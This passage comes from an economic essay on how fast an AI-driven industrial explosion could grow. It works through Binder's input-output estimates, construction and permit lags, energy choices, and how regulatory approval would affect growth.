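Clancy thought that governments would eventually update their rules, but slowly. He also pointed out that Besiroglu's political argument assumes very powerful AI from the start. If other obstacles keep AI from becoming that valuable, the pressure to change the rules never builds. This is a good objection to relying on political pressure alone, but it is weaker for hardware approval, because a company with a finished machine and no permit can show a legislature what the delay costs.

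Besiroglu's more practical reply about slow tests was that a richer economy could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. An aircraft manufacturer could likewise shorten certification by building more prototypes and flight-testing them in parallel.

### Growth without a shortage of workers

Clancy's argument concerns the value of output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, instead estimates how fast physical output could grow. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work in industry but that production methods otherwise stay the same. Factories can then make workers as they make any other product, so growth depends on how quickly factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

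Binder calculates this from input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. A more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, combines the 2017 tables with figures on the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how fast they wear out. If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything, output has three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

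Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ax* is the materials and services that production uses up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the highest *g*.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, which owns $60 million of buildings and machines and produces $100 million of goods a year. It uses $46 million of those goods as materials and $6 million to replace worn-out capital. The remaining $48 million is new capital, so the industry grows at 48 ÷ 60 = 0.8 a year. Because the new capital starts producing straight away, growth compounds continuously, and output doubles in 0.87 years.

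The results for the real tables depend on what the calculation includes. These figures assume that factories run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
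| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The central estimate assumes that robots cost $30,000 each. In the technical account, making robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth is still extraordinarily fast, but the slowdown is not small, which seems to conflict with Binder's claim that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much.

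Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Generation grows slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. Most new power plants also need permits.

### The narrow and wide counts at maximum growth

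The fastest-growing mix of industries looks very different from today's. The first three columns below come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the last applies the American rules.

| Sector | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth | Main prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | Project permits |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | Mostly none |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | None |
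| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | Mostly none |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | Mostly none, except radio equipment |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | Emissions certificate |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% | None |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | None for the servers |

The narrow count is zero in these sectors unless it includes vehicles, in which case it rises from 1.8 to 6.2 percent. Civil aircraft and medical devices make up most of today's narrow count of products, but neither is on the list. An economy devoted to expanding industry would need some cargo aircraft but hardly any medical devices.

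If 95 percent of construction needs a permit, the wide count for the same sectors rises from 4.5 to 18.5 percent of output, or from 6.3 to 24.7 percent with vehicles. But the listed industries that mostly need no approval rise even more, from 3.8 to 38.5 percent. Permits would cover a larger part of the economy, and far more machinery that needs no approval would depend on each permitted building.

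The table is most useful for showing which industries would have to expand fastest. Its percentages are not shares of GDP, and they use current prices, which would change greatly. The listed sectors make up only 64 percent of output at maximum growth.

The fastest-growing mix gives little support to Andreessen's forecast. It leaves out education and health care because they don't help to build factories, but people in such an economy could still spend most of their own money on doctors and teachers. Machinery could dominate physical production and still become so cheap that it counted for little in GDP, as Clancy expects of transformed industries. The covered share of GDP could therefore move differently from the covered share of physical production.

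### Why new buildings take a larger share of investment

Structures make up about 49 percent of the capital in Binder's model. They make up a smaller share of investment when the economy grows slowly, because much of what companies buy replaces old equipment. A company can put a new machine in an old building without a building permit, but it needs permits to double its number of factories.

Suppose an economy has equal amounts of structures and equipment, and that structures wear out at 3 percent a year and equipment at 15 percent. If both stocks grow by 2 percent a year, the economy must build new structures equal to 5 percent of the existing stock and new equipment equal to 17 percent, including replacements. Structures then make up 23 percent of investment. If both stocks grow by 60 percent a year, the economy must build 63 percent for structures and 75 percent for equipment, and structures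 make up 46 percent of investment.

Fast growth thus doubles the share of this investment that needs project permits, even though the rules and the mix of capital stay the same. A third of American fixed investment needs a project permit today, but that figure covers housing and software too, so the shares are not directly comparable.

### Solar and nuclear power

Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore estimates growth with an all-electric energy supply.

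| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix, without depletion | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Both alternatives are slower because they need more capital for each unit of energy. The choice between them affects the narrow count much more than it affects growth. All energy would come from hardware under facility licensing if the economy ran entirely on nuclear power, and none would if it ran on solar panels and batteries. But avoiding reactors lengthens the doubling time by only about a tenth, so reactor licensing alone could hardly stop such an economy from growing.

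The comparison is rough. It understates the cost of a dependable solar supply, because four hours of storage would not carry a factory through the night. But it also favours nuclear power by assuming that every plant enters service as soon as its parts are made, although reactors take much longer to build than solar farms.

### How construction lags slow growth

A factory that takes a year to build ties up steel and concrete that could have been producing something. In today's economy this costs little, perhaps 5 percent interest. In an economy that doubles every ten months, capital left idle for two years misses more than two doublings.

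*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives structures and equipment separate lags. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials are used six months before it is finished and the last just before, so the average lag is about three months. Construction time, which excludes any wait for permission to build, is now one to two years for most factories. But Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and the paper describes three to six months as plausible for robot crews working around the clock.

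A simplified version shows how the lag works. It is an illustration, not Binder's full model. Suppose the economy would grow at 0.8 a year without lags, that half its capital is structures, and that each structure enters service τ years after the economy has paid for it. By then the economy is e^(gτ) times as large. To have enough structures when they are needed, it must therefore produce e^(gτ) times as many now as it would without the lag. Growth satisfies

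*g* × (0.5 × e^(*g*τ) + 0.5) = 0.8

The left side is the capital the economy has to produce, and the right side is what it can produce, both per unit of capital in service. With a one-year lag, *g* is about 0.58. Structures then take up 0.51 of the available 0.80 and equipment only 0.29, although the economy needs equal amounts of both in service.

| Lag for structures | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
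|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.87 years |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 1.0 year |
| 1 year | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 3.5 years |

The full model gives similar growth rates when only structures have a lag: 0.60 for a one-year lag and 0.49 for a two-year lag. Even with long lags, growth is far above anything in American history, because the doubling time rises less than in proportion to the lag. Lengthening the lag from one year to four, for example, nearly doubles the doubling time.

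These lags permanently lower the growth rate because each generation of factories builds the next, so the delay recurs every generation. By contrast, an economy that always uses technology five years out of date eventually grows as fast as one that is up to date.

### Why waiting for a permit can cost less

A four-year permit wait is not equivalent to a four-year lag in the equation, because most of the capital in a building isn't tied up until construction starts. Before that, the developer has usually paid for drawings, fees and perhaps land, but the steel, concrete and machines remain free for other projects.

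Suppose a building needs a permit that takes two years and then has an effective construction lag of six months. If the developer commits 5 percent of the building's cost before getting the permit, only that 5 percent is tied up for the full two and a half years.

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction lag only | 0.67 | 1.0 year |
| Two-year permit wait, 5% of the cost committed early | 0.63 | 1.1 years |
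| Two-year permit wait, all of the cost committed early | 0.42 | 1.7 years |

The middle case depends on developers applying two years ahead for buildings that a much larger economy will need. At that growth rate, they would have to apply to build 3.5 times as much as they were starting at the time. After five years, the permit office would be receiving 23 times as many applications per year. If its capacity didn't keep up, the wait would lengthen and the calculation would no longer hold. Developers would also have to guess where customers, power lines and suppliers would be, and some would guess wrong.

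Approval slows growth much more when it comes at the end of a project. If a finished building and all its machines stand idle for a year while the owner waits for permission to operate, the whole capital stock has a one-year lag. The equation becomes *g* × e^(*g*τ) = 0.8, and growth falls to 0.49 even if construction takes no time. A one-year wait after building therefore slows growth more than a two-year wait before it. This makes occupancy certificates and operating licences more important than one would expect from how long they usually take.

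According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the summary of Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder, the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That claim is too strong if regulation keeps finished capital idle for additional years, but more reasonable if the delay comes before construction starts.

### Objections to the estimate

Chip production could be slower than the tables imply. An advanced chip factory needs highly specialised machines from very few suppliers, and an industry average can hide this dependence. In Binder's economy, electronics grow from 1.1 to 6.4 percent of output, so chips are not a large part of the capital to be built. But a small industry can still delay a large one that has no substitute for its product. Plausible estimates of the computing an automated worker would need also span four orders of magnitude. Chip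 designs need no approval before sale, so this possible bottleneck would remain even without any approval rules.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises other growth forecasts, including Erdil and Besiroglu's, for relying on models in which capital has no diminishing returns. Normally, a second lathe adds less output than the first if there is still only one machinist. Binder's calculation avoids this problem because the economy also builds robots to do the machinist's work. But factories can't produce land with permission to build, and if that land became scarce, each further robot would add less.

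Binder assumes that workers freed by automation would move to the tasks machines can't do. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. Jones and Tonetti are more cautious about such weak links. Moving workers would only partly ease the limits set by approval, because former factory workers could retrain as building inspectors but that wouldn't change a county board's vote.

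Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables describe what industry could do if its owners reinvested nearly everything and AI could already run it. They don't estimate when AI will be able to do that, whether owners will choose to invest that much, or how many building sites governments will approve.

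### Whether rules could stop the growth

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could keep every other country from acquiring the technology.

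Suppose two economies start at the same size and differ only in how long their structures wait for approval, one year in the first and four years in the second. The first economy would be more than three times as large as the second after five years and 11 times as large after ten. A government could ignore a delay of a few months, but it could not ignore the pressure created by a gap this large.

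Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that if AI sped up chip production as well as software and chip design, countries such as China and the Gulf states might play a large part in the growth, because they combine strong industry with more permissive rules. Slow approval might then do more to move growth abroad than to prevent it.

Competition between jurisdictions is a weaker remedy inside a country with uniform rules, because a developer can leave a county that refuses a solar farm but can't avoid a federal requirement by moving to another state. Existing residents may also prefer a quiet neighbourhood to an industrial boom whose profits go elsewhere. Binder's argument makes a permanent worldwide ban look implausible, but it is compatible with delays of many years in particular places.

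### Approval at each stage of an industrial explosion

Binder's estimate starts when machines can already do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note whose methods they describe as rough. Each stage would face different approvals.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might track a worker's movements through a phone camera and give advice during the task, or reorganise a whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The pace would depend partly on regulation and on how readily people adapted.

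Early gains would probably come more easily than later ones, because growth that uses existing buildings and machines needs little hardware approval. But a factory can't make ten times as many cars without far more steel and electricity, so companies would need permits for mines and power plants well before output grew tenfold.

The second stage is fully automated robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar compare the value American factories add each year with the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI might run the factories much better than people do, which could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would require building factories in weeks, so they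 raise this estimate to about a year as well. Project permits matter most at this stage, because growth requires new factories.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build larger structures, and the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that reproduction this fast is physically possible, although fruit flies can't do industrial work such as building power plants.

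Any fixed wait matters more as production gets faster. If better technology raised the 0.8 in the lag equation to 8, an economy without lags would double in about a month. With a one-year lag for structures, doubling would take just over four months, and the tenfold improvement in production would raise the growth rate by a factor of only 3.4.
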